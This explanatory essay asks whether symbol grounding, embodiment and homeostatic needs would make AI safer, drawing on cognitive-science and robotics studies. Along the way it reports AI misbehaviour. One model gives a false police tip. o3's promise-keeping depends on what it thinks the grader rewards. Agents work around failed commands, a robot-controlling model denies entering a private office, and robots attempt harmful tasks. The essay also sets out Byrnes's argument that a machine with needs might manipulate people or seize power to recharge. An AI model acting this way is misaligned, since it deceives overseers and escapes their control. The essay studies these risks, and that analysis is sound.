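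A newer prototype builds a new model for each problem. Given the results of some canoe races, it writes down assumptions, such as that strong athletes tend to try harder. It then turns these into code and estimates each athlete's strength. If it learns that Ness had an energy drink before a race, it can add that cause to the program, and a win is then weaker evidence that Ness is strong. In such cases, the prototype came closer to human judgements than a language model reasoning alone.

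Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary and admits that cognitive scientists wrote part of the code for the most accurate models. The case against language models rests partly on their uneven abilities. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a hard high-school mathematics contest but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. Newer models may have closed that gap. The essay's claims are also more about coherence and efficiency than safety. The agent it describes picks the actions with the highest expected utility, which is reward minus cost, so the agent too would need a well-chosen reward. If it uses a language model to write its programs, a translation error could make it reason soundly about the wrong situation.

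### Older designs and the scaling reply

Researchers have tried to build a mind from parts before. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began Soar in the early 1980s, and John Anderson developed ACT-R, mostly in the 1990s. Both combine a working memory with long-term memories and a store of if-then rules. When Soar's rules don't determine what to do next, the system creates a subgoal, works out an answer and saves it as a new rule. Psychologists use ACT-R to predict how long people will take on a task and what mistakes they will make.

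Neither became a general AI system, mainly because people had to supply so much of the knowledge. Programmers wrote rules for each new field, and a Soar program that flew simulated military aircraft needed thousands of them. The systems could learn, but mostly by recombining what their programmers had put in. They had no good way to turn millions of photographs or pages of ordinary prose into rules.

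In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds this pattern throughout the history of AI. Chess researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argues that building in human insight helps at first, but progress then levels off, and general methods that can use more computation overtake it. Because the contents of minds are too complex to write by hand, he concludes, engineers should build in only methods that let a system make its own discoveries. The hand-picked rooms and subgoals of the 2022 navigation task are the kind of built-in human knowledge he warns against.

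Defenders of brain-inspired designs can answer that they build in a structure and let the system learn the contents. Sutton's own account is compatible with this, since he lists convolution among the few notions that modern vision networks still use. Rao and colleagues note that studies of the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks. Part of the objection also no longer applies to Tenenbaum's programs, because language models can now write code and a person doesn't have to write each program.

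Sutton does not think the lesson favours language models either. In an interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that they use massive computation but also put in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel asked why such learning could not start from a language model, and Sutton replied that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it. His argument supports the brain-inspired case for learning by acting. It gives less support to any particular hierarchy, although Rao and colleagues see similarities to their proposal in both Sutton's later OaK architecture and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's design.

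The history of chess and speech recognition is evidence about performance, not safety. A weaker system might be worth using if people could correct it more reliably. But if it were much weaker, companies would have strong commercial reasons to keep using language models, and the safer design would protect few people.

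## Do language models lack symbol grounding, and would grounding make them safer?

Rao and colleagues' plan to connect a language model to networks for vision and touch reflects an old worry that a system which learns words only from other words never connects them to the things they stand for. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Language models once looked like a clear case of it, but they now produce sensible text about colours, pain and justice, and people disagree about whether this solves the problem or avoids it.

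### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never reaches anything they understand. Someone who already speaks English might still manage it, as cryptologists do with ancient languages, because they can match the symbols to a language they know and to their experience of the world. Harnad thought the task would be impossible for someone learning a first language, and he saw that as the closer comparison for a program that only manipulates symbols. The program's output means something to its users, but this doesn't show that the program understands it, since the words in a book also mean something to readers without the book understanding them.

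The problem is related to John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces convincing Chinese replies by following written rules. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Mollo and Millière, points out that Harnad was more hopeful. He proposed a solution in which a system would first store copies of its sensory input, which would let it tell one horse from another. It would then learn which features reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to whatever detects those features. Once it had enough names like this, it could learn others by description, such as "foal" from "young horse".

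Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the features. He aimed his argument at programs that follow explicit rules for combining symbols, and he did not count neural networks among them. A language model is a neural network that turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, so Mollo and Millière ask what could connect the vectors to the world.

### Why ungrounded models do so well

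Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, returned to the subject in a long dialogue with GPT-4. He admits that its abilities surprise him but still thinks it has no grounding at all. People ground some words directly, by learning through trial and error what to do with the things they name. A castaway might learn this way which mushrooms on an island are safe to eat. Someone who already knows could instead describe the safe ones, but the description helps only if the castaway has already grounded the words in it. A system with no direct grounding therefore gains none from descriptions, however many it reads.

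Harnad and his colleagues have estimated how few words a person would need to ground directly. They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. The smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others by definition alone contained about 1,000 words. Children do not learn to talk from dictionaries, and Harnad expects people to ground far more words than this minimum, whereas on his account GPT-4 has grounded none.

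Harnad's explanation for language models' success starts with the people who wrote the training text. Their words were grounded, and what they chose to write has a structure. The sentence "the cat is on the mat" does not resemble a cat, but Harnad suspects that a vast number of sentences together mirror the world in some way, and that a model can detect this where no person could read enough to see it. He also mentions that as neural networks learn to sort difficult cases, their internal representations of things in the same category move closer together, and those of things in different categories move apart. This might partly make up for a model's lack of senses. He calls these ideas hunches and does not test them.

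There is some evidence that text does have such a structure. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review comparisons of vectors that different networks learned separately from text, images and sound. In one experiment, researchers matched image vectors to word vectors without captions, using only the similarities within each set. The resulting classifier labelled 51% of pictures correctly in a ten-class test, where guessing would get 10%. Ramidi and Scharp doubt that the shared pattern reveals the fundamental structure of reality. Dragons don't exist, but they also have a consistent place in the pattern, near serpents and monsters. The pattern may also partly reflect that all the data come from human life on Earth.

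### Borrowed meaning

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that language models have no grounding of their own, but argue that they get around the problem by using text that people have already grounded. Their diagram shows two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world. The person can consult texts and interpret them, or prompt a model and interpret its output. The diagram also has an arrow for direct experience from people to the world, but none from the model. A model trained on many sentences about Paris has learned that people write "Paris is the capital of France", which they distinguish from learning that Paris is the capital.

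They call an answer sound when

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the person's situation, $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is the set of claims a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ is the set of claims the user finds in the model's output. Any claim in $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ that is not in $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is a hallucination. By this definition, an Air Canada chatbot hallucinated when it invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. A support chatbot at the payments company Klarna also hallucinated when it gave correct advice on writing Python code, because nothing in the company's documents supported that advice.

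Floridi and colleagues regard such failures as an unavoidable result of lacking grounding. The test does not establish this, because an airline clerk who misremembers the refund policy also fails it, even though the clerk has a body and has used grounded words all their life.

### Meaning passed along a chain

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (Pavlick, 2023) argues for the opposite view, which Pavlick describes as a minority opinion among specialists, to show that the debate is still open. She uses her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, as an example. Almost no reader has met Jean or seen a picture of her, yet the name refers to her because readers got it from someone who knew her. People learn about most things this way, through a chain of speakers and writers that leads back to someone who observed the thing. Pavlick suggests that a language model trained on human text joins the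 chain as people do. On this view, patterns of word use are enough for meaning if they have the right causes.

The example supports language models less than it seems to, because readers can understand the name only if they already know what a grandmother is, which is the condition Harnad sets for learning from descriptions. Another of Pavlick's arguments avoids this difficulty by using conceptual role semantics, the theory that a word gets most or all of its meaning from its role in thought and inference. For example, the phrase "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" means something although nobody can point to the baby. Floridi and colleagues reply that the roles of human concepts depend on sensing and acting, and that a model reproduces only the outline of those roles.

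The outline that models learn from text can be quite accurate. Pavlick's group gave language models examples that linked colour words to colours, covering the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red. The largest models could then work out the word for a distant colour such as navy much more often than chance, though far from perfectly. They seem to have learned from text roughly how colours relate to one another, and then used the examples to match words to colours.

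Mollo and Millière also think a model's internal states can refer to things in the world, partly because human feedback can give those states the function of matching the facts. Floridi and colleagues answer that any such link still depends on human grounding. They extend the argument to models trained on images and to robots, whose camera data they count as one more kind of representation. This extension is harder to accept, because a robot's camera records whatever is in front of it, whether or not anybody has described it, and human eyes also send the brain coded signals. Floridi and colleagues say that people have experience and machines do not, but that changes the subject from reference to consciousness. Harnad, who separates the two questions, would count a robot as grounded if it could deal with the things its words name as well as a person can, and he leaves open whether it would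 feel anything.

Harnad's verdict on language models is harder to apply to agents. An agent trained by trial and error to edit software can find, open and delete the things that the word "file" refers to. Harnad's standard for grounding is learning to do the right thing with the right kind of thing. By that standard, the agent may have grounded "file" and a few similar words, though Harnad would probably object that it has no senses or limbs.

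### Two identities for every word

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, tested whether a network learns to connect words with scenes when it is trained only to predict the next token. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of speech with young children, which include notes on what was happening. Each word had one vocabulary item for its use in scene notes and another for its use in speech. At the start of training, the network therefore had no more connection between "book" in a note and "book" in speech than between "book" and "horse".

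After training, the researchers gave a model a scene that contained a book, followed by an unfinished line of speech such as "I love this". They compared the probability of the spoken word "book" with its probability when the scene contained something else, such as a toy. The average difference is the grounding information gain:

$$G_\theta(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,u}\left[\log \frac{P_\theta(v_{\text{LAN}} \mid c,\, v_{\text{ENV}})}{P_\theta(v_{\text{LAN}} \mid c,\, u_{\text{ENV}})}\right]$$

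Here $v$ is the word being tested, $u$ is a different word, $c$ is the rest of the context and $\theta$ is the model's weights. LAN marks a word in speech and ENV marks a word in the scene. If the model gives "book" a probability of 0.20 when the scene contains a book and 0.05 when it contains a toy, the gain is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A gain of zero would mean the scene made no difference. The researchers tested 100 common nouns, each in ten contexts and against the other 99.

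The gain rose steadily during training in transformers and in Mamba-2, a state-space model that carries a summary of the past from token to token. Early in training, the gain was largest for words whose two forms often appeared near each other in the data, but that relationship later weakened while the gain kept rising, so how often the forms appear together does not fully explain it. LSTMs, an older kind of network that also carries a running summary, showed almost no gain. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how LSTMs compress the past and to their inability to look up an earlier item by its content.

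Wu and colleagues also located the connection inside a 12-layer transformer, mostly around layers 7 to 9, in attention heads, which are small components that copy information from earlier tokens to where the model predicts the next one. Switching off the heads that carried information from the scene raised the model's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right word, from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves the word's typical probability. Switching off the same number of other heads had almost no effect. The evidence about layers and heads comes only from transformers, though they also report the gain in prediction for Mamba-2.

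Wu and colleagues accept that their transcript experiments can be read as a study of how symbols connect to each other, since the scene in a transcript is also made of words. They therefore repeated the work with photographs and dialogues about them, using an image network trained only on pictures. The effect was smaller but followed the same course. Floridi and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of the study, reply that a photograph is still a representation. Even so, the results count against the claim that predicting tokens can never tie a word to something outside the text. Some architectures fail to make this connection, but the transformer, which most language models use, is not one of them.

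Wu and colleagues suggest monitoring these heads to detect unreliable answers before the model gives them, though they have not tested this. Monitoring might, for example, catch a model describing a dog that isn't in the picture.

### Abstract words and bodily words

Most words that matter for safety, such as "harm" and "justice", do not refer to anything visible. Chlapanis, Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, studied how 21 language models handle such words. They repeated with the models an experiment in which people read an abstract noun and listed the properties, situations or associations that came to mind. They sorted the answers into four categories: sensing and movement, emotion and other internal states, social life, and associations with other words. For each category, they tested whether the nouns that drew many such answers from people also drew many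 from a model.

The best model had an average correlation of about 0.38 with people, where 1 is a perfect match. Two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. The models produced too many word associations and too few answers about emotions and internal states, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger models did no better. A second experiment, with different words and categories, gave almost the same result, 0.37 for the strongest models and 0.92 for people.

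The same models did much better when the researchers asked them to rate how strongly a word relates to emotion, colour, morality and 11 other dimensions. The best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. On this task, larger models did score higher. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when they gave ratings and 32% when they listed properties. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models encode these dimensions reasonably well but do not use them as people do when they produce words freely.

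The researchers also examined two small Gemma models and found patterns of internal activity, called features, that tracked the human ratings. Some tracked sensory dimensions on which the models' own ratings were poor. When the researchers artificially strengthened a feature related to social life, the model listed more social properties. Some of the knowledge that the models appear to lack may therefore be present but unused.

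Results on bodily associations are similarly mixed. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) describes a study in which Xu and colleagues had four models rate about 4,000 words. The models matched people best on qualities such as pleasantness and concreteness, less well on the senses, and worst on movements of the hands, feet and other body parts. GPT-4 and Gemini, trained on images as well as text, beat the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM on qualities related to vision. These models are old, but the pattern suggests that the kind of data matters, and better data does not require a new architecture. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) had GPT-4 rate ambiguous words in sentences, such as "table", which can mean furniture or a grid of data, and it also did reasonably well.

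Further training on human ratings can recover some of the missing bodily information. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, fitted simple statistical models that predict people's ratings from vectors learned only from text. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.62 on average, and were better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell. The new ratings also correlated at 0.62 with an older set of human ratings. The comparison is loose, because the older set covers fewer words and the models were fitted to the new ratings. Still, text clearly contains a good deal of information about what things look and sound like.

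### How grounding could make a system more reliable

These experiments measured predictions, lists and ratings. None tested whether a model with more human-like concepts behaves better, but grounding could plausibly help in two ways.

One is by showing a system which situation it is in. People in different situations may type the same prompt $c$. Floridi and colleagues show that a system is certain to be sound, whichever situation applies, if it keeps to claims that hold in all of them:

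$$P_{\text{AI}} \subseteq \bigcap_{h\,:\,p(h)=c} P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

where $p(h)$ is the prompt that a person in situation $h$ would type. Suppose one person asks "Can I take these with wine?" about vitamin tablets and another asks it about sleeping pills. A system that sees only the text can safely say little more than that it depends on the tablets. If a camera shows the label, the system has fewer situations to allow for and can safely say more. This benefit does not depend on who is right about meaning, since Floridi and colleagues would simply count the camera image as additional content.

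Grounding might also help a system apply an instruction to cases that nobody foresaw. A nurse told "don't hurt the patient" does not need a list of everything that hurts. If a model's concept of harm rests mainly on word associations, its judgments may match people's on stabbing and poisoning, which writers describe often, but differ on new cases. That would make the model less stable and its developers' instructions a less reliable way to give it a goal.

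The results of Chlapanis and colleagues give this worry some support. They also suggest that asking a model to rate how harmful acts are is a weak check, because models' judgments match people's most closely when the dimension is named in the question. If asked, Claude Haiku 4.5 could probably have explained how its false tip to the Philadelphia police might hurt a bereaved family, but its task didn't include that question.

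### Knowing what harm is and caring about it

A concept can also come to mind at the right moment and have no influence on whether a person acts. An interrogator who tortures prisoners needs a good understanding of pain, but uses it only to choose the method.

A model's behavior can also change a great deal without an obvious change in its concepts. Højmark and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 a promise-keeping task, and whether the late copy kept its promise depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. There is no reason to think the researchers had changed its idea of a promise.

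Chlapanis and colleagues also found that pre-trained models listed properties moderately closer to those people listed than models that had also been post-trained. Developers use post-training partly to make models behave better, so improving a model's behavior may sometimes make its associations less human-like. The comparison is imperfect because the pre-trained models needed worked examples to do the task, and these can affect the answers.

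Floridi and colleagues go further and argue that language models cannot act for reasons. A model makes no commitments it could be held to, and when a reward signal changes its weights, it does not consider whether the signal was justified. They conclude that responsibility stays with the people who build and use the system. That is sensible, but it does not make the system less dangerous, because a command to delete files deletes them whether or not the model means anything by "delete".

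Some philosophers would object to separating understanding from motivation. According to motivational internalism, anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive to avoid it. If so, a system with no such motive would not be making real moral judgements, and one that did make them would be somewhat safer. But a stronger motive could override that one. Developers also could no longer use ratings and lists to show that a system had the full concept. They would have to look at how the system behaves, which is what they wanted the concept to predict.

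Researchers could test the connection more directly by training one copy of a model until its free associations with words such as "harm" and "promise" match people's, and giving another copy the same amount of unrelated training. They could then give both copies the promise task. If human-like concepts influence conduct, the copy with human-like associations should keep its promise more often than the other copy when the grader appears to reward breaking it.

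## Does having a body, or bodily needs, make an AI safer?

A child who touches a hot stove learns something about the word "burn" and also gets a reason to avoid stoves. Harnad proposed grounding words by giving a system senses and limbs. That would teach the system about the word, but it wouldn't give it a reason to avoid heat. A robot arm with a heat sensor can register 200 °C and carry on, unless its designers program it to avoid heat.

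In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Neuron* in April 2026), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues want AI to have both external embodiment, which is sensing and acting in a physical or simulated world, and internal embodiment, which is tracking and regulating its own internal state. They think AI research has concentrated on robots and simulated worlds and neglected internal states, which they expect to matter for safety.

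### Why bodily costs might restrain behaviour

An animal keeps its temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow ranges, a process called homeostasis. When one of these values drifts, the body corrects it, so a person who gets too hot sweats and looks for shade. Kadambi and colleagues argue that signals from inside the body are therefore a different kind of data from sights and sounds. A room can be bright or dark without harming anyone, but a body temperature of 42 °C is an emergency.

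Internal signals also affect what people remember and how they respond to one another. When a dinner guest asks "Where is the salt?", the listener works out where their own hand is, how to hold the shaker, and that the guest wants them to pass it. In the language models that Kadambi and colleagues describe, separate components turn pictures and sounds into vectors, which the language model processes to produce an answer. No component tracks the system's own condition. When users asked DeepSeek's model what it was, it often generated "ChatGPT", because that was the most likely text in that context.

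The safety argument starts from the limits that a body places on behavior. Kadambi told McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*, that AI systems have "no built-in costs or disincentives", whereas an animal has to stay stable and estimate risks to survive, which limits what it does. In UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body,'* Marco Iacoboni, a senior author of the article, says that without internal costs a system has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors, resist manipulation or behave consistently. The internal signals that create these costs would not have to copy biology. They could track uncertainty, confidence or processing load, as long as they persisted over time and influenced what the system did.

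Training can leave a language model with lasting habits of caution, even though nothing penalises the finished model while it answers a user. Kalai and colleagues propose instilling more of these habits by deducting points for wrong answers. A signal that runs while the model works could still help. For example, if an agent's uncertainty rose each time a command failed, it might slow down or ask for help in situations where Claude sometimes worked around the obstacle. A programmer could get part of this benefit from a counter that stops the agent after three failed attempts.

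Iacoboni's point about manipulation is less convincing. Interrogators exploit hunger, fear and exhaustion, and somebody could threaten or bribe a system that has needs. It is also doubtful that bodily needs would make a system consistent. Kadambi and colleagues want variables such as energy and heat stress to change what the system finds rewarding, so it might respond differently to the same request when its battery is nearly empty. That could be sensible in a delivery robot, but it would give developers more conditions to test before they could call the system stable.

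The article proposes a research programme and contains no experiment on safety. The closest evidence it cites for self-monitoring comes from small networks trained to predict their own internal activity while learning to classify. The networks became more efficient and performed better, but these are gains in ability rather than safety.

### Walking dots

The article's main example of how lacking a body affects an AI is a perception test. It uses point-light displays, which show only about a dozen dots at the main joints of a human body. People see a person almost at once, but Google's Gemini 2.0 described one display as a constellation. Later Gemini models recognised the figure much more often, but turning the picture by 20 degrees confused every model the researchers tried, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

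A household robot that recognises people only when they are upright would be dangerous to someone who has fallen.

It is less clear that having a body would fix the problem. According to UCLA Health, people pass the test because a lifetime of moving around anchors their perception. But both UCLA Health and Kadambi and colleagues mention that newborns, who have never walked, pass it too, so some of the ability must come from something other than practice, perhaps evolution. The Gemini models also improved from one version to the next without acquiring bodies. Kadambi and colleagues expected more training and better architectures to fix such errors, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

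### Language models in robot bodies

Kadambi and colleagues also reported in 2025 that language models did badly on tests of acting in physical surroundings. Progress since then has been fast. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Parada calls it the company's most capable model of this type in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The system picked and packed items with 96% success in a factory pilot at Mercedes-Benz, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

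General-purpose language models can now also control robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, had them control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scenes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

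Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing a package, and Astra made no mistakes on a toy piano or an abacus. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, puts general language models in first and second place, ahead of every architecture built specifically for robots. Performance depends heavily on how engineers connect the model to the robot. Anthropic found in July 2026 that models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained beforehand. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) took the second approach with a real humanoid, giving GPT Astra a memory of the room and a library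 of ready-made skills, such as picking things up and opening drawers. In a kitchen it had never seen, the robot threw out spoiled milk and fetched a user's medicine that was out of view at the start.

These models learned about kitchens mostly from text and pictures, and engineers attached the body afterwards. Much competent action therefore does not depend on learning through a body from the start. Such learning may help with laundry, since a sleeve slips and folds in ways that people rarely describe in writing. The results also leave part of Kadambi and colleagues' case untested, because practice in the Artificial Analysis test added to a model's notes and code without changing its weights. The model had already been trained on other data and used the robot as another tool.

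### Does acting in the world improve judgement?

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic fellowship project, tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when a scenario was described in text, but they behaved much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same scenario. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

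The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the figures don't estimate how often robots would do this in homes. But they show that an AI's good answers in text can be a poor guide to how it will behave in a robot.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that the models often failed to understand their surroundings, which probably explains many of the errors involving knives. A written scenario may use the word "toddler", but a model working from a robot's camera has to notice how old a small figure near a table is and why that matters. Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar gap for abstract words, where models did best when the question named the dimension it was about. Better perception, or more experience of acting, could well reduce this kind of error.

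The private office case is different because a model that knows or suspects where it has been and denies it is being dishonest, not misperceiving. Controlling a robot gave the model something to be dishonest about, and more accurate perception would have improved its knowledge of where it had been without making it more honest.

Models also carry out harmful instructions through robots. In September 2026 a group called Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test with real two-armed robots. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 were given five deliberately hazardous tasks. In 300 trials the models explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time.

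*AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) describes requests that included stabbing a baby doll, mixing bleach and putting a screwdriver in a toaster. (The 97% must rest on a different count, because 22 refusals out of 300 is already 7%.) Current language models can explain in text why nobody should put a screwdriver in a toaster, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the attempts. A model might reasonably have treated some requests, such as stabbing a doll, as a harmless test, but not the toaster request.

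Older models did badly too. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* summarises a study in which every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The scenarios included helping in a kitchen and assisting an older adult at home. The researchers based the harmful requests partly on FBI reports of technology-based abuse, such as stalking.

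Training can make a model safer in a robot. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, the newest of Google DeepMind's ASIMOV robot-safety benchmarks, measures whether a robotics system resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The company reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, according to EconoTimes. Google's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* describes an earlier robot-reasoning model as the company's safest up to that point because it complied better with safety policies. RoboHarm tested different models with plain requests, so its results do not contradict the ASIMOV-Jailbreak result. Together, they suggest that a model's behavior in a robot depends on whether its developers trained and tested it for that setting.

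None of these cases suggests that controlling a body improved a model's judgement. It did increase the harm that bad judgement could do, since a dangerous answer in a chat does nothing until a person acts on it. Popular AI concludes that machines need physical limits that do not depend on the model's willingness to refuse. A cap on a gripper's force protects a toddler whether the error lies in the model's perception or in its goals. Such a cap improves control without requiring human-like cognition.

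A fairer test of external embodiment would compare a model that learned by acting in simulated homes with a copy trained only on the recordings. If the first model did better on the private office case as well as the knife case, bodily experience would have improved something besides perception.

### Two agents and one supply of food

One experiment on internal embodiment is small enough to check by hand. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) asked whether agents with needs of their own will learn to help each other. They took the idea from capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it.

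Their simplest simulation has two agents, each with an energy level that is either High or Low. At every step, an agent with High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to Low. It then stays Low until it gets food. One agent, the Possessor, has the food. At each step it either eats, which sets its own energy to High, or passes the food, which sets its partner's energy to High. The partner can only wait. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the run ends.

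The agent's need takes the form of a drive, a number that grows as its state gets less desirable:

$$D(s) = -\ln P^{*}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the energy state and $P^{*}(s)$ is how desirable the designers make that state, which is 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. The drive is therefore about 0.05 when energy is High and about 3.00 when it is Low. The agent earns reward by reducing its drive:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

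where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. With $\beta$ set to 1, going from Low to High is worth $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.94.

An agent that cares only about its own drive gains nothing by passing food to its partner. If it is well fed, eating keeps its energy High for certain, while passing carries a 10% chance of dropping to Low. The expected loss from passing is therefore $0.1 \times 2.94$, or about 0.29, over one step. Such an agent always does better by eating, even when its energy is High and its partner is starving.

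Yoshida and Man then added the partner's drive to the agent's own:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}, \qquad w = 0.5$$

Feeding a hungry partner is now worth $0.5 \times 2.94$, or about 1.47, which is five times the expected loss from passing the food. An agent that is hungry itself still does better to eat first, because its own meal is worth 2.94. If both agents are well fed, the agent also does better to eat, because passing only protects the partner from a 10% risk, which is worth about 0.15. These calculations cover only one step, and the trained agents could learn to look further ahead, but they show how the added term changes the best choice and how much that depends on the weight. At $w = 0.1$, the gain from feeding a hungry partner would only equal the expected loss, and at lower weights an agent that looked one step ahead would let its partner starve.

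The researchers trained agents under four conditions, which differed in whether the agent could observe its partner's energy and whether the partner's drive counted as part of the agent's own.

| Condition | Observes the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in its own | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
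| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the partner was hungry |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food more often when the partner was hungry |

Both agents survived for long periods only in the affective and full empathy conditions. An agent that could see its partner starving but had no stake in its partner's condition behaved much like one that could not see it. When the agent did have a stake, seeing its partner's condition helped it save the food until the partner needed it.

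The same pattern appeared in two more complicated worlds. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from the far end of a corridor and carry it back to a trapped partner. In the other, both agents moved around a field. An agent could no longer move if its energy fell too low, and either could have an accident that left it helpless until the other brought food. Each therefore had a selfish reason to keep the other healthy, but without coupling they still did not learn to help. This counts against the idea that a machine will treat people well because it depends on them.

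### The need did not produce the care

In these experiments, the agent cared for its partner because of the added term; with the need alone, it ate while its partner starved. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also concludes that helping requires some motivation beyond an agent's regulation of its own state.

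Kadambi and colleagues cite the finding and accept that agents helped each other only when their internal states were coupled. They still present it as support for internal embodiment, and suggest that safety could emerge from a "shared sensitivity to homeostatic variables". For that sensitivity to be shared, a designer has to program each agent to respond to another agent's hunger and decide how much it counts. The designer still faces the ordinary problem of specifying a reward function, which now includes a term for other agents' needs.

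An agent could even help its partner without having bodily needs of its own. If its drive depended only on its partner's energy, it would pass the food at every step, since it would have nothing to lose. In this small world, the agent's concern for its partner has to overcome its own hunger.

Having needs did help with one thing, reading the partner. In a further experiment, the agents could not see each other's energy directly. Each instead displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned what its own expressions meant, then used that to interpret its partner's. In the corridor, full-empathy agents that had learned to read expressions kept both agents alive for an average of about 2,600 to 2,800 steps, compared with about 1,100 to 1,200 for those that had not. Agents without coupling lasted only about 300 to 370 steps, whether or not they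 had learned to read expressions.

This is the experiment's best argument for giving a machine inner states, but it depends on Yoshida and Man having given both agents the same fixed link between energy and expression, as members of one species might have. A robot with a low battery doesn't look or sound like a hungry person. It would have to learn the signs of human distress from people, and language models already learn a great deal about those signs from text.

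Energy is also unusually easy to care about, because it is a single number and both agents do better when it is high. Human welfare has no agreed scale, and people sometimes choose painful things, such as surgery or a marathon. Even in the simulations, agents that cared about their partners' energy without observing it handed out more food than their partners needed. A robot that was sensitive to distress but poor at telling when help was welcome could often bother people with help they didn't want.

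### A reason to guard the charger

Bodily needs may also give a machine a reason to resist people. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes this objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). In Yann LeCun's design, a fixed module scores discomfort and the system plans to keep the score low. LeCun says the module might include hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that if designers make the system uncomfortable when its battery is low, and it works out that people might not want to recharge it, it has a motive to sweet-talk them into doing so or, better still, to reach a position where it can recharge without anyone's permission. The system has the same motive to gain power over its situation if people might cause it pain or fail to prevent it.

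This is instrumental convergence, with the battery as the goal instead of shoe sales. But a machine with hunger always has something to protect, even when nobody has asked it to do anything, whereas a language model waiting for a request has no task to protect.

One reply is that people also feel hunger and pain and are often excellent colleagues, so companies should just treat their machines well. Byrnes answers that people have other motives too, including kindness for its own sake. Sociopaths also get hungry, but they do not reliably repay good treatment and may cooperate only as long as it benefits them. Yoshida and Man's simulations are consistent with this answer, because agents that had needs but no coupling never learned to help. Byrnes also doubts that designers could supply kindness with a learned score for human joy and pain.

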